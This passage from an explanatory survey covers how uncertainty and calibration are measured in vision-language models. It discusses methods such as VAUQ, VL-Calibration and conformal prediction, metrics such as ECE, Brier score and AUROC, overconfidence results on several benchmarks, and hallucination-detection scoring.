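In *VAUQ* (Vision-Aware Uncertainty Quantification), Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tried to detect answers of this kind. They first showed that text-based methods handle them badly, by pairing each question with an ordinary picture and one that contradicted common knowledge. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the discrimination of token entropy dropped by 40.9% on the second kind.

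Their method checks whether the model becomes less certain when it loses the part of the picture it seemed to use:

1. The model answers, and the tester computes the average entropy over the answer's tokens.
2. The tester adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each image patch in the middle and later layers of the model, and removes the patches with the most.
3. The tester computes the entropy of the same answer again with only the remaining patches.
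4. The final score is entropy − α × (entropy after removal − entropy), where α is a weight that the tester chooses. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the answer "a cup" has an entropy of 0.50, which rises only to 0.55 after the removal. With α set to 1, the score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The answer "a cat" to a question about what is under the table might also have an entropy of 0.50, but one that rises to 1.50 when the cat is removed. Its score would be 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50. Entropy alone rates the two answers as equally uncertain, while VAUQ rates "a cup" as much more doubtful.

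Park's team compared VAUQ with eight other methods on four models and four datasets. VAUQ had the best discrimination in 14 of the 16 combinations, though sometimes by only 0.1 percentage points. Its largest lead was with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the questions with paired pictures, where it scored 0.77 and the next best method, semantic entropy, scored 0.64. With InternVL3.5-8B on the same questions, a method that blurs the image and rephrases the question scored slightly higher than VAUQ (0.67 against 0.65).

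VAUQ requires access to the model's internal attention, which rules out most commercial models. The tester also has to choose α, the layers and the share of patches to remove. VAUQ may be less suited to negative questions. If a table is bare, for example, the evidence for that is spread across the whole table, and there is no object to remove.

VAUQ's score and entropy can both rank answers, but neither is a probability. To measure calibration, a tester must first convert the scores into probabilities by using labelled questions to find how often answers with each score are right.

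### Which method works best

Seifi's team compared methods that need no extra training on 12 open models and five benchmarks. The table gives each method's average discrimination by answer length. "Runs" is the number of times the tested model processes the question, including once to produce the answer.

| Method | Runs | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
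| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For short answers, token entropy at a temperature of 1 is nearly as good as the best method and uses less than a fifth of the compute. It is almost useless for long answers, probably because uncertainty about one word is a poor guide to whether several sentences are right. The figures in the middle column are less certain than the others because they come from a single set of 200 questions.

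The researchers then chose the method by answer length, using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. They also ran each question again with an instruction to reply "unknown" if unsure, and flagged the original answer if the model replied "unknown". The combined method took three runs and had an average discrimination of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy. The instruction performed poorly by itself (0.60), but it flagged some errors that the other scores missed.

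None of these methods is good enough to rely on alone. If a user tolerates errors in 20% of accepted answers, kernel language entropy lets the models answer 51% of the short questions. A ranking that placed every correct answer above every wrong one would let them answer 78%, because the models get 62% right and 0.62 / 0.8 is about 0.78.

### Two doubts in one number

A model can give a wrong answer because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. Suppose someone gives a model a blurred photograph of a café menu and asks what three coffees would cost. The model's confidence may be 50% for the price of one coffee but 99% for the multiplication. If it reports a single confidence figure for the answer, the user can't tell whether to take a sharper photograph or check the arithmetic.

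Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, also argue that a single number tends to hide doubt about the picture, because the language prior dominates it. They train a model to describe the image and state a visual confidence, then reason and state a second confidence. The harmonic mean of the two is the overall confidence:

Overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

In the menu example, the harmonic mean is 0.66. Xiao and colleagues chose it because it stays closer to the lower number than an ordinary average does. If the answer needs both steps to be right, 0.66 is still too high, because the chance that both are right can't exceed the lower figure, 0.5. The training partly compensates by rewarding the model when its overall confidence matches its accuracy.

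Training the visual confidence is harder, because the data don't record whether the model interpreted the image correctly. The researchers estimate this by hiding 80% of the image patches and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. They treat a large change combined with low entropy as a sign that the model relied on the image and interpreted it with high confidence. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with a discrimination of 0.75, so it is useful but noisy.

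| Qwen3-VL-4B, average of 13 benchmarks | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 42.1 | 0.52 |
| Trained with one confidence | 70.4% | 16.7 | 0.69 |
| Trained with two, but no visual estimate | 70.1% | 16.4 | 0.68 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 9.8 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from training the model to state any confidence accurately. Splitting the confidence into two numbers made almost no difference until the researchers added the visual estimate and a heavier penalty for wrong descriptions that made little use of the image. A tester who asks a model without this training for two numbers may therefore gain little.

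The full VL-Calibration method helped lower the model's confidence when the image was missing. On a set of mathematics problems sent without their pictures, average confidence was 0.70 before training, 0.53 after training with a single confidence score, and 0.22 after training with VL-Calibration. With the pictures, the averages were 0.93, 0.94 and 0.83.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction avoids giving a confidence figure. It returns a set of options that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In its simplest form it works like this:

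1. The tester runs the model on labelled questions, say 99 of them, and records 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct option.
2. The tester sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. (The position is 90% of the number of questions plus one.)
3. For each new question, the set includes every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the café example, the set contains "a cup" (0.70) and "nothing" (0.20), but not "a vase" (0.07) or "a book" (0.03). The model's first choice is wrong, but the set includes the right answer and shows the user that the model is uncertain between two options.

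Azad's team applied this to 16 models on six multiple-choice datasets with a target of 90%. More accurate models produced smaller sets. With the simple method above, InternVL3-8B had an accuracy of 56.8% and its sets averaged 3.2 options, while LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 32.4% and its sets averaged 4.7. Most questions had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of them", so LLaVA-1.5-7B's sets excluded few of the options.

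The researchers conclude that more accurate models also estimate their own uncertainty better. Set size is weak evidence for this because it depends heavily on accuracy. InternVL3-8B answered 90.4% of the ScienceQA questions correctly, so it could meet the target by returning only its first choice every time, and its sets averaged 1.0 options. A fairer test of uncertainty would compare models with similar accuracy.

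The method needs token probabilities and, in this form, a fixed list of options. Its 90% guarantee is an average over many questions, so the rate may be lower for some types of question. The guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the ones used to set the threshold. A tester who sets the threshold on ordinary questions and then uses it on adversarial ones can't expect the sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

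## Scoring the match between confidence and correctness

Once a tester has a confidence figure for every answer, the next step is to compare those figures with which answers were right. The usual measures are expected calibration error, the Brier score, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve, and they can disagree about which of two models is better. These invented results for 100 answers serve as an example for all four:

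| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 35 | 50% | 45 points |
| 75% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 25 points |
| 45% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 5 points |
| All (average 86%) | 100 | 49 | 49% | 37 points |

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group of answers weighted by its size:

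ECE = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

In the example, this is 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.37. On average, the model's confidence is 37 percentage points away from its accuracy. The ideal is 0. Many papers multiply the figure by 100, so 0.37 and 37% are the same result.

The formula takes absolute differences, so a model that is 20 points too confident gets the same ECE as one that is 20 points too cautious. The average confidence and accuracy published alongside ECE usually show whether the model is too confident or too cautious.

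### The Brier score

The Brier score works on single answers instead of groups:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 95% confidence scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The model in the example scores 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence every time, even though that would give no information about which answers are right.

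A model gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score when its confidence equals its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 with a confidence of 70% and 0.30 with a confidence of 100%. ECE lacks this property, because a model can bring it to zero by using its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer.

When the answers fall into groups with the same confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts. With a for overall accuracy, they are:

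Brier score = a(1 − a) + average squared gap − variance of accuracy between groups

For the example, the score is 0.2499 + 0.1545 − 0.0009 = 0.4035. The first term is the score the model would get by stating 49% confidence every time. The second is the penalty for poor calibration. The third is the credit for differences in accuracy between confidence groups, which is close to zero here because the model's accuracy is about the same at every confidence level.

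The two measures can rank models differently. In the text-only tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and an ECE of 0.141, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.183 and 0.110. Sonnet's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but Opus was more accurate (74.5% against 70.8%), which explains part of its better Brier score. If each model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, Opus would have had a Brier score of 0.190 and Sonnet 0.207, so Opus improved on that baseline by 0.041 and Sonnet by 0.024.

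The baseline a(1 − a) also makes Brier scores hard to compare across benchmarks. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so the same score can be good on a hard set and bad on an easy one.

### AUROC

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half:

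AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 49 right and 51 wrong answers, which make 2,499 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 620 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,349. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (620 + 674.5) / 2,499, or about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

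*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% when asked about tables of text. Its AUROC was 0.522, barely above the 0.5 expected if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

### The risk-coverage curve

Someone who plans to accept only the more confident answers needs to know how many errors will remain. The risk-coverage curve plots this for every possible threshold:

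- Coverage = accepted answers / all answers
- Risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

In the example, accepting only the answers with 95% confidence gives a coverage of 70% and a risk of 50%. Adding those with 75% confidence raises coverage to 90% and leaves risk at 50%. Accepting every answer gives a risk of 51%. The curve is almost flat, so setting a threshold would discard answers without making the rest much more reliable. If the model had ranked all its right answers first, risk would be zero up to a coverage of 49%, and 30% at a coverage of 70%.

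Some papers summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The area is about 0.50 for the example and 0.16 for the perfect ranking. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because a model that makes few mistakes has a low curve whatever its confidence. A tester with a particular use in mind can instead read off the coverage at the highest acceptable risk.

### Three models with the same accuracy

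Two more hypothetical models, also right 49 times in 100, show how far the measures can diverge. One always states 49% confidence, while the other states 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk for the 49 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 50% |
| Always 49% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 99% if right, 98% if wrong | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0% |

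A low ECE alone doesn't show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model with a constant confidence of 49% has a perfect ECE but no discrimination. The third model has the worst ECE and Brier score, but a user who discovered the pattern in its confidence scores could accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. A tester can correct those scores by rescaling them on labelled questions, but rescaling can't help the 49% model because its scores are all the same.

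*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a real model close to the useless extreme. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 everyday questions about photographs, with token-based confidence above 90% on every answer and 99.9% on average. Only 55.6% of the answers were right, so ECE was 0.443. The paper concludes that this confidence has no value for filtering answers. That is true for any ordinary threshold, but scores that are all above 90%, like those of the third invented model, can still rank right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC of the unrounded confidences would therefore be a better test. The paper also suggests that its method of combining token probabilities over short answers may have pushed the confidences towards 1.

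### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Most models use more than three confidence levels, so to calculate ECE, testers usually sort the answers by confidence into ten bins of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and treat each bin as a group.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, the choice of bins doesn't affect ECE. Putting all 100 answers from the example into a single bin still gives 0.86 − 0.49 = 0.37. The choice matters when the model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. For example, a model might give 50 answers a confidence of 62% and get 40 right, then give another 50 a confidence of 68% and get 25 right. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall between 60% and 70%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 18 points, so ECE is 0.18.

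Very many bins cause the opposite problem, because each bin then holds few answers and chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.10 with ten answers in each of ten bins, and about 0.01 with 1,000 answers in each. ECE values below 0.1 from a few hundred questions are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

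Bins can also hold equal numbers of answers. This avoids nearly empty bins but works badly for stated confidence, because hundreds of answers may share the same value, such as 95%, and the program has to split them arbitrarily. The study of questions about tables used a smoothed version of ECE that needs no fixed bins.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports both ECE and the largest gap in any bin. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a slightly lower ECE than Qwen-VL-Chat (0.075 against 0.079), but its largest gap was wider (0.246 against 0.193). The largest gap helps identify a confidence range to distrust, but the bin it comes from may contain only a few answers. Testers should publish the bin boundaries and the number of answers in each bin, and preferably every confidence figure, so that others can recalculate the scores.

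### WorldVQA's confidence test

Zhou and colleagues measured the stated confidence of five models on WorldVQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can name something in a picture. They prompted each model to give as much detail as possible, make a best guess, and end with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Asking for a guess discourages refusals, so the test also covers questions that a cautious model would normally decline to answer.

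Besides ECE, the team reports the slope of accuracy plotted against confidence, which measures how much accuracy rises as confidence rises and gives more weight to confidence levels with more answers. The slope is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0 if accuracy is the same at every confidence level. The accuracies in this table come from the main test, which used a different prompt and left out questions about people.

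| Model | ECE | Slope | Accuracy, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3% | 0.396 | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 0.541 | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 64.8% | 0.261 | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 69.0% | 0.252 | 23.5% |

All five models were severely overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence for more than 85% of its answers. Only GPT-5.1 made substantial use of low confidence scores. Zhou and colleagues consider its estimates more honest in that respect, although its ECE is higher than Kimi K2.5's.

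ECE is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1 here. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE can't exceed 100% minus its accuracy. Based on accuracy in the main test, that ceiling is about 54% for Kimi K2.5 and 76% for GPT-5.1. Kimi's ECE is 71% of its ceiling, Gemini's is 84% and GPT-5.1's is 56%. By this rough comparison, GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence to its ability better than the others did.

A slope far below 1 is not enough to show that a model is systematically overconfident, although Zhou and colleagues interpret it that way. A model that is right 35% of the time at 20% confidence and 65% of the time at 80% confidence has a slope of 0.5, but it is underconfident at 20% and overconfident at 80%. A model whose confidence is always ten points too high is systematically overconfident, yet its slope is 1.

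The slope can also depend on very few answers. A weighted line through the three groups in the worked example has a slope of 0.16. If one more of the ten answers given at 45% confidence had been correct, accuracy would have been 50% in every group and the slope would have been 0. Gemini's slope must also depend heavily on the small share of its answers given at less than 95% confidence.

Moonshot AI makes WorldVQA and Kimi K2.5, which has the best result on both measures, as the company points out in Kimi's announcement. With thousands of questions, the gap of about six points in ECE between Kimi and Gemini is too large to be luck, but it could reflect how Moonshot chose the questions. The company has released its evaluation scripts, so another laboratory can repeat the test, ideally on questions that Moonshot didn't select.

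### How removing easy questions creates overconfidence

Filtering out easy questions can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right, so its calibration is perfect. The benchmark builder then removes 600 easy questions, all of which the model answered correctly. The model got 300 of the remaining 400 right, or 75%. The benchmark now shows a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy, although the model's answers and confidence have not changed.

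If a is the original accuracy and r is the share of questions removed, all of which the model had answered correctly, the new accuracy is (a − r) / (1 − r). Removing 80% of the questions in this example would lower accuracy to 50% and widen the gap to 40 points.

A model whose confidence follows question difficulty is less exposed. Suppose a second model also gets 900 right, but states 100% confidence for the 600 easy questions and 75% for the other 400.

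| Model | ECE, all 1,000 | ECE, hard 400 | AUROC, all 1,000 | AUROC, hard 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% if easy, 75% if hard | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

After filtering, the second model's ECE is still zero, but its AUROC falls to chance because its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, not right answers from wrong ones among the hard questions. AUROC scores from a filtered set therefore transfer no better than ECE scores.

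A benchmark can measure a model's calibration fairly only if the builder selects questions by their difficulty. If the builder keeps only the questions that the model got wrong, the model's accuracy is zero, and any confidence above zero counts as overconfidence, however good its estimates are. A builder who filters questions with one set of models should measure calibration on different models.

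Some of the overconfidence measured on WorldVQA may come from its filtering, but how much depends on how many easy candidates the builders removed, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence must have been around 91% (its accuracy plus its ECE). For filtering alone to explain the 44-point gap between confidence and accuracy, the builders would have had to discard about five of every six candidates, all of which Gemini answered correctly. Some of the overconfidence is therefore probably real, but the 44-point gap is not an estimate of how overconfident Gemini is about the pictures people usually send it.

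On any adversarial set, expected calibration error shows how confident a model remains on questions chosen because models fail them, but it doesn't measure calibration in ordinary use. To measure both, a benchmark's builders can also report confidence scores for a random, unfiltered sample.

### Stated confidence across types of model

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of stated confidence in multimodal models. It covers ten models of three types. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, are trained to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, also write out intermediate steps. The two visual reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, use images within those steps. The table shows accuracy and ECE for five of the ten models on college-level questions (MMMU-Pro), factual questions (VisualSimpleQA) and mathematics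 problems with diagrams (MathVision).

| Model | Type | MMMU-Pro | VisualSimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7%, ECE 0.047 | 73.6%, ECE 0.085 | 56.0%, ECE 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7%, ECE 0.174 | 66.5%, ECE 0.069 | 52.4%, ECE 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4%, ECE 0.245 | 70.6%, ECE 0.145 | 51.0%, ECE 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0%, ECE 0.321 | 67.1%, ECE 0.275 | 43.0%, ECE 0.535 |
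| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8%, ECE 0.392 | 49.6%, ECE 0.371 | 40.8%, ECE 0.580 |

The two visual reasoning models had the lowest ECE on every test in the study, including three on video. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On MathVision, o3 was only five points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was 34 points lower. On MMMU-Pro, o4-mini was less accurate than o1 but better calibrated.

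Xuan and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that reasoning suited to images is critical for reliable confidence, because it comes from only two models, both made by OpenAI. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training at the same time. On several tests, o3 also did so much better than o4-mini that the result looks more like a property of o3 than of models that reason this way.

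The results on MathVista, another set of mathematics questions, deserve less weight. All ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0% on it, although they ranged from 38.7% to 73.7% on MMMU-Pro. This narrow range suggests that something other than ability limited the scores, perhaps the way a program read the answers. If the program marked right answers wrong, it would also have made every model look more overconfident.

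The team also gave models the same problem as a picture and as text, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. Most models had a higher ECE with the picture. Over four subjects, o1's ECE rose from 0.109 with text to 0.265 with pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 0.200 to 0.431, while o3's fell from 0.081 to 0.037. Many problems were also harder to solve as pictures, so part of the rise probably comes from accuracy falling while confidence stayed high.

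Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, tested four models on Vietnamese exam questions, each shown as a single image containing the text and a diagram, chart or traffic scene. After each answer, they asked the model for a confidence figure in a second turn. The last column is average confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
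| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 96.8% | 48.2% | +45 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 93.2% | 33.8% | +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6% | 76.1% | 28.5% | +26 points |
| o3 | 74.0% | 56.7% | 17.7% | −17 points |

GPT-4.1 expressed almost complete confidence in all its answers, and about half of them were wrong. o3 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but nearly all of that error came from too little confidence. A user who accepted only answers with confidence above 80% would probably have rejected many of o3's correct answers. ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and the two problems need different corrections.

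Gemini's ECE is 12 points larger than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. If the figures cover the same answers, Gemini must have been underconfident on some of them and overconfident on most. A few confidence scores of zero recorded for correct answers could produce this effect, so the individual scores are worth checking.

VMMU attributes better calibration to "thinking" models, which reason before answering. But o3 was the only such model in its calibration test, so VMMU and the study by Xuan and colleagues both depend heavily on o3.

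Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the picture that matched a description from a grid of similar dogs, baskets or abstract shapes. The models' stated confidence often exceeded their accuracy. Ranking the results by ECE almost exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.96). This happens when confidence is always high. If every answer comes with a confidence of 95%, ECE is 95% minus accuracy and adds no information beyond accuracy. Wang and Rambow therefore prefer to plot accuracy against confidence.

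Models are also poorly calibrated on difficult factual questions without images. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of questions about different cultures, reports ECEs of 34.1% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, 39.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2% for Qwen3-Next. For most models, only 20–50% of the answers with a stated confidence above 90% were right.

Larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. In tests on medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that accuracy generally rose with model size, but ECE and AUROC did not improve correspondingly.

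### Good scores from confidence that ignores the reasoning

Training can lower ECE a great deal, as Xiao and colleagues showed with VL-Calibration. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, examined whether the resulting confidence depends on what the model actually wrote before giving it. They compared a small version trained this way with the model it was built from, Qwen3-VL-4B, in three experiments:

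1. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one, keeping the rest of the text. The spread of confidence figures hardly changed in 82–90% of cases for the trained model, compared with about 40% for the original.
2. They hid a growing share of the model's own text from it before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly until three quarters of the text was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden.
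3. They looked for places where the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck", and measured confidence just before and just after. Confidence didn't systematically fall in either model.

A larger version of the trained model had an ECE of 0.081, which would normally count as good. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the particular answer. The invented model that stated 100% confidence for easy questions and 75% for hard ones did this, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.83.

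Such confidence is still useful for deciding which kinds of question to send to a person, but much less so for noticing that the model misread a particular picture. To test for this, Yang's team proposes giving the model a flawed and a sound version of the same reasoning and measuring how much more confident it is in the sound one. One limitation is that another model wrote the reasoning, and a model may respond differently to its own mistakes.

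### Probabilities for individual stretches of text

A single confidence score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each system receives an image, a question and an answer it did not write. For each character of the answer, the system estimates the probability that the character is part of a hallucination. It also labels each hallucinated span as an invention, a wrong description of something visible, a misreading of text, a miscount or something else. The competition therefore tests systems that detect hallucinations, not a model's confidence in its own answers.

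*Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a paper from one of the teams, gives an example in which the image shows exactly three apples and the answer is "There are five apples and a banana". The system should mark "five" as a miscount and "a banana" as an invention. Several annotators mark each answer, and the target for each character is the share of annotators who marked it. If two of three mark "five", the target for each of its four letters is 0.67.

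The answers come from SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 items in English, French, Italian and Chinese, with photographs from HaloQuest and from a collection of objects with odd properties, such as a three-legged cat. Five open models wrote 18,400 of the answers. People wrote the other 1,600 and put in errors deliberately, so that the test would not go out of date with those five models. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), who built the dataset, found in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* that annotators agreed more often about the human-written answers. About 15,200 items were for training and 4,800, including all the human-written ones, were for testing. According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), 74.7% of the English training answers contain at least one stretch marked as an error.

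The organisers calculated three scores for each answer and averaged them:

- Correlation compares the order of the system's probabilities across the characters with the order of the annotators' shares. It is 1 if the two orders match.
- Labelled correlation does the same separately for each type of hallucination.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = characters marked by both the system and the annotators / characters marked by either.

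Suppose the annotators mark "five" and "a banana", a total of 12 characters counting spaces, and a system marks "five apples" and "banana", a total of 17. The two sets of marked text share 10 characters and together cover 19, so IoU is 10/19, or 0.53.

The correlation rewards putting probabilities in the right order, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration, although Vázquez and colleagues say it rewards well-calibrated confidence. A system that divided all its probabilities by ten would keep the same correlation, even though they would then be far too low. IoU counts any probability above zero as a mark, so a system that gives a doubtful word a probability of 1% is scored as if it had been certain. A builder who wants to test calibration should add a Brier score over characters, with the annotators' shares as the outcomes.

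Twenty-seven teams took part. Correlations for the best system in each language ranged from 0.55 in English to 0.61 in Chinese, and IoU was about 0.5. Averaged over the languages, the best labelled correlation was 0.46, so systems were worse at naming the type of error than at locating it.

These scores include credit for marking nothing in a correct answer. A baseline that never marked anything scored 0.155 in English because it got full marks on the 15.5% of test answers that were clean, meaning they had no annotated hallucination. The best English system had an IoU of 0.49. Its average on the answers with errors was between 0.39 and 0.58, depending on how many of the clean answers it recognised. Across languages, systems marked nothing in 31–46% of answers, although only 16–26% were clean. The organisers suggest separately scoring the decision whether to mark anything, which would make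 the results easier to interpret.

Development scores sometimes predicted final results poorly. *SpanCalib-VLM* (2026), which describes one entry, reports a correlation of 0.413 on English answers held out from the training data and 0.321 on the official test. The human-written answers, which appear only in the test, may explain some of the drop.

Vázquez and colleagues also warn that the ranking is uncertain. When they repeatedly drew random samples of the test answers, the top English system's rank on labelled correlation varied from first to tenth. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because each sample seems to have been much smaller than the test set. With all 1,201 English answers, the baseline's score of 0.155 should have a 95% margin of about 0.02, but the published range runs from 0.03 to 0.30. Even so, the two best English systems were only 0.008 apart on labelled correlation,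 which is too little to tell which is better.

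## Judging how far a score carries over to real use

A benchmark score describes how a model answered a fixed set of items with one prompt and one scoring program. Someone who wants to use the model to describe photographs or answer questions about medical scans has to infer from that score how it will behave on other material. Researchers have tested several of these inferences and found some much more reliable than others.

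### From yes/no answers to free descriptions

People are more likely to ask a model what is in a picture than whether it contains a cup. To see whether the two kinds of answer agree, Li and colleagues compared two models' POPE answers with the captions the same models wrote.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the model denied in POPE | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Denied objects that appeared in its captions | 0 | 5 |
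| Objects it mentioned in captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Mentioned objects that it confirmed in POPE | 664 | 961 |

MiniGPT-4 failed to confirm 73 of the objects it had mentioned in its captions, but it denied only five of them. Perhaps these figures differ because many of the other answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". *ReCo* (2025), a paper on reducing hallucination, reports that MiniGPT-4 gives a clear "yes" or "no" to such questions less than 30% of the time, so small changes to the scoring program can greatly change its results.

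The agreement is close, but the captions were probably short. If they covered POPE's 500 images, InstructBLIP mentioned only 1.3 objects per image and MiniGPT-4 2.1. InstructBLIP's measured hallucination rate in short captions was also only 2.6%. At that rate, about 17 of the 664 objects it mentioned would have been hallucinated, a small sample for testing whether a model answers "no" when asked about objects it has hallucinated.

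Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found much less agreement in long captions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images and then asked it about each object it had invented. In one example, the model described a clock on the wall but answered "no" when asked whether the image contained a clock. Removing the invented objects that the model said were absent lowered CHAIR_i from 14.3% to 9.3% and CHAIR_s from 49.0% to 36.0%.

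Of every 100 objects the model mentioned, 14.3 were hallucinated. Removing 5.5 of these leaves 8.8 hallucinated objects among 94.5, or 9.3%. The model therefore contradicted itself by denying nearly 40% of the objects it had hallucinated, and it confirmed the other 60%.

By comparison, Jayakumar and Thilak found that the same model wrongly confirmed only 12% of the absent objects in POPE's adversarial set. The model is thus far more likely to confirm an object it has invented in a description than another plausible absent object, which suggests that the two tests measure related weaknesses. But a model with a low false positive rate on POPE can still often invent objects in long answers. Almost half of this model's descriptions contained at least one invented object.

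Training can also affect scores on the two kinds of test differently. *THRONE* (2024), a benchmark that checks the objects in free descriptions, reports that several newer models generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on its own test. But when Chen and Yang's team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed descriptions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, it got worse both on POPE and at describing images. A developer who claims to have reduced hallucination should therefore report both kinds of test.

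POPE also asks about at most nine of the 70 or more MSCOCO classes that are missing from a typical image. *THRONE* extended POPE to every class and image, and the scores of all 11 models fell sharply. The paper concludes that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, but part of the fall may come from the changed balance of questions. Suppose an image contains five of the 80 classes, and a model says "yes" to 90% of the classes that are present and 5% of those that are absent. On a balanced set of questions, 95% of its "yes" answers are correct. Asked about all 80 classes, it gives on average 4.5 correct and 3.75 false "yes" answers, so its precision drops to 55% although its false positive rate is still 5%.

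These studies used models that are now old, and they counted only MSCOCO's 80 classes. Someone who needs reliable descriptions from a current model should score a sample of its descriptions at the length users will see.

### From one benchmark to another

Li and colleagues also checked whether models that do well on POPE do well on ordinary questions about images. They used A-OKVQA and GQA, and built the POPE questions from automatic labels.

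| | POPE F1, A-OKVQA | Question answering, A-OKVQA | POPE F1, GQA | Question answering, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 87.2 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 62.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.5 | 38.7 | 67.1 | 42.2 |
| LLaVA | 66.6 | 50.5 | 66.6 | 47.6 |

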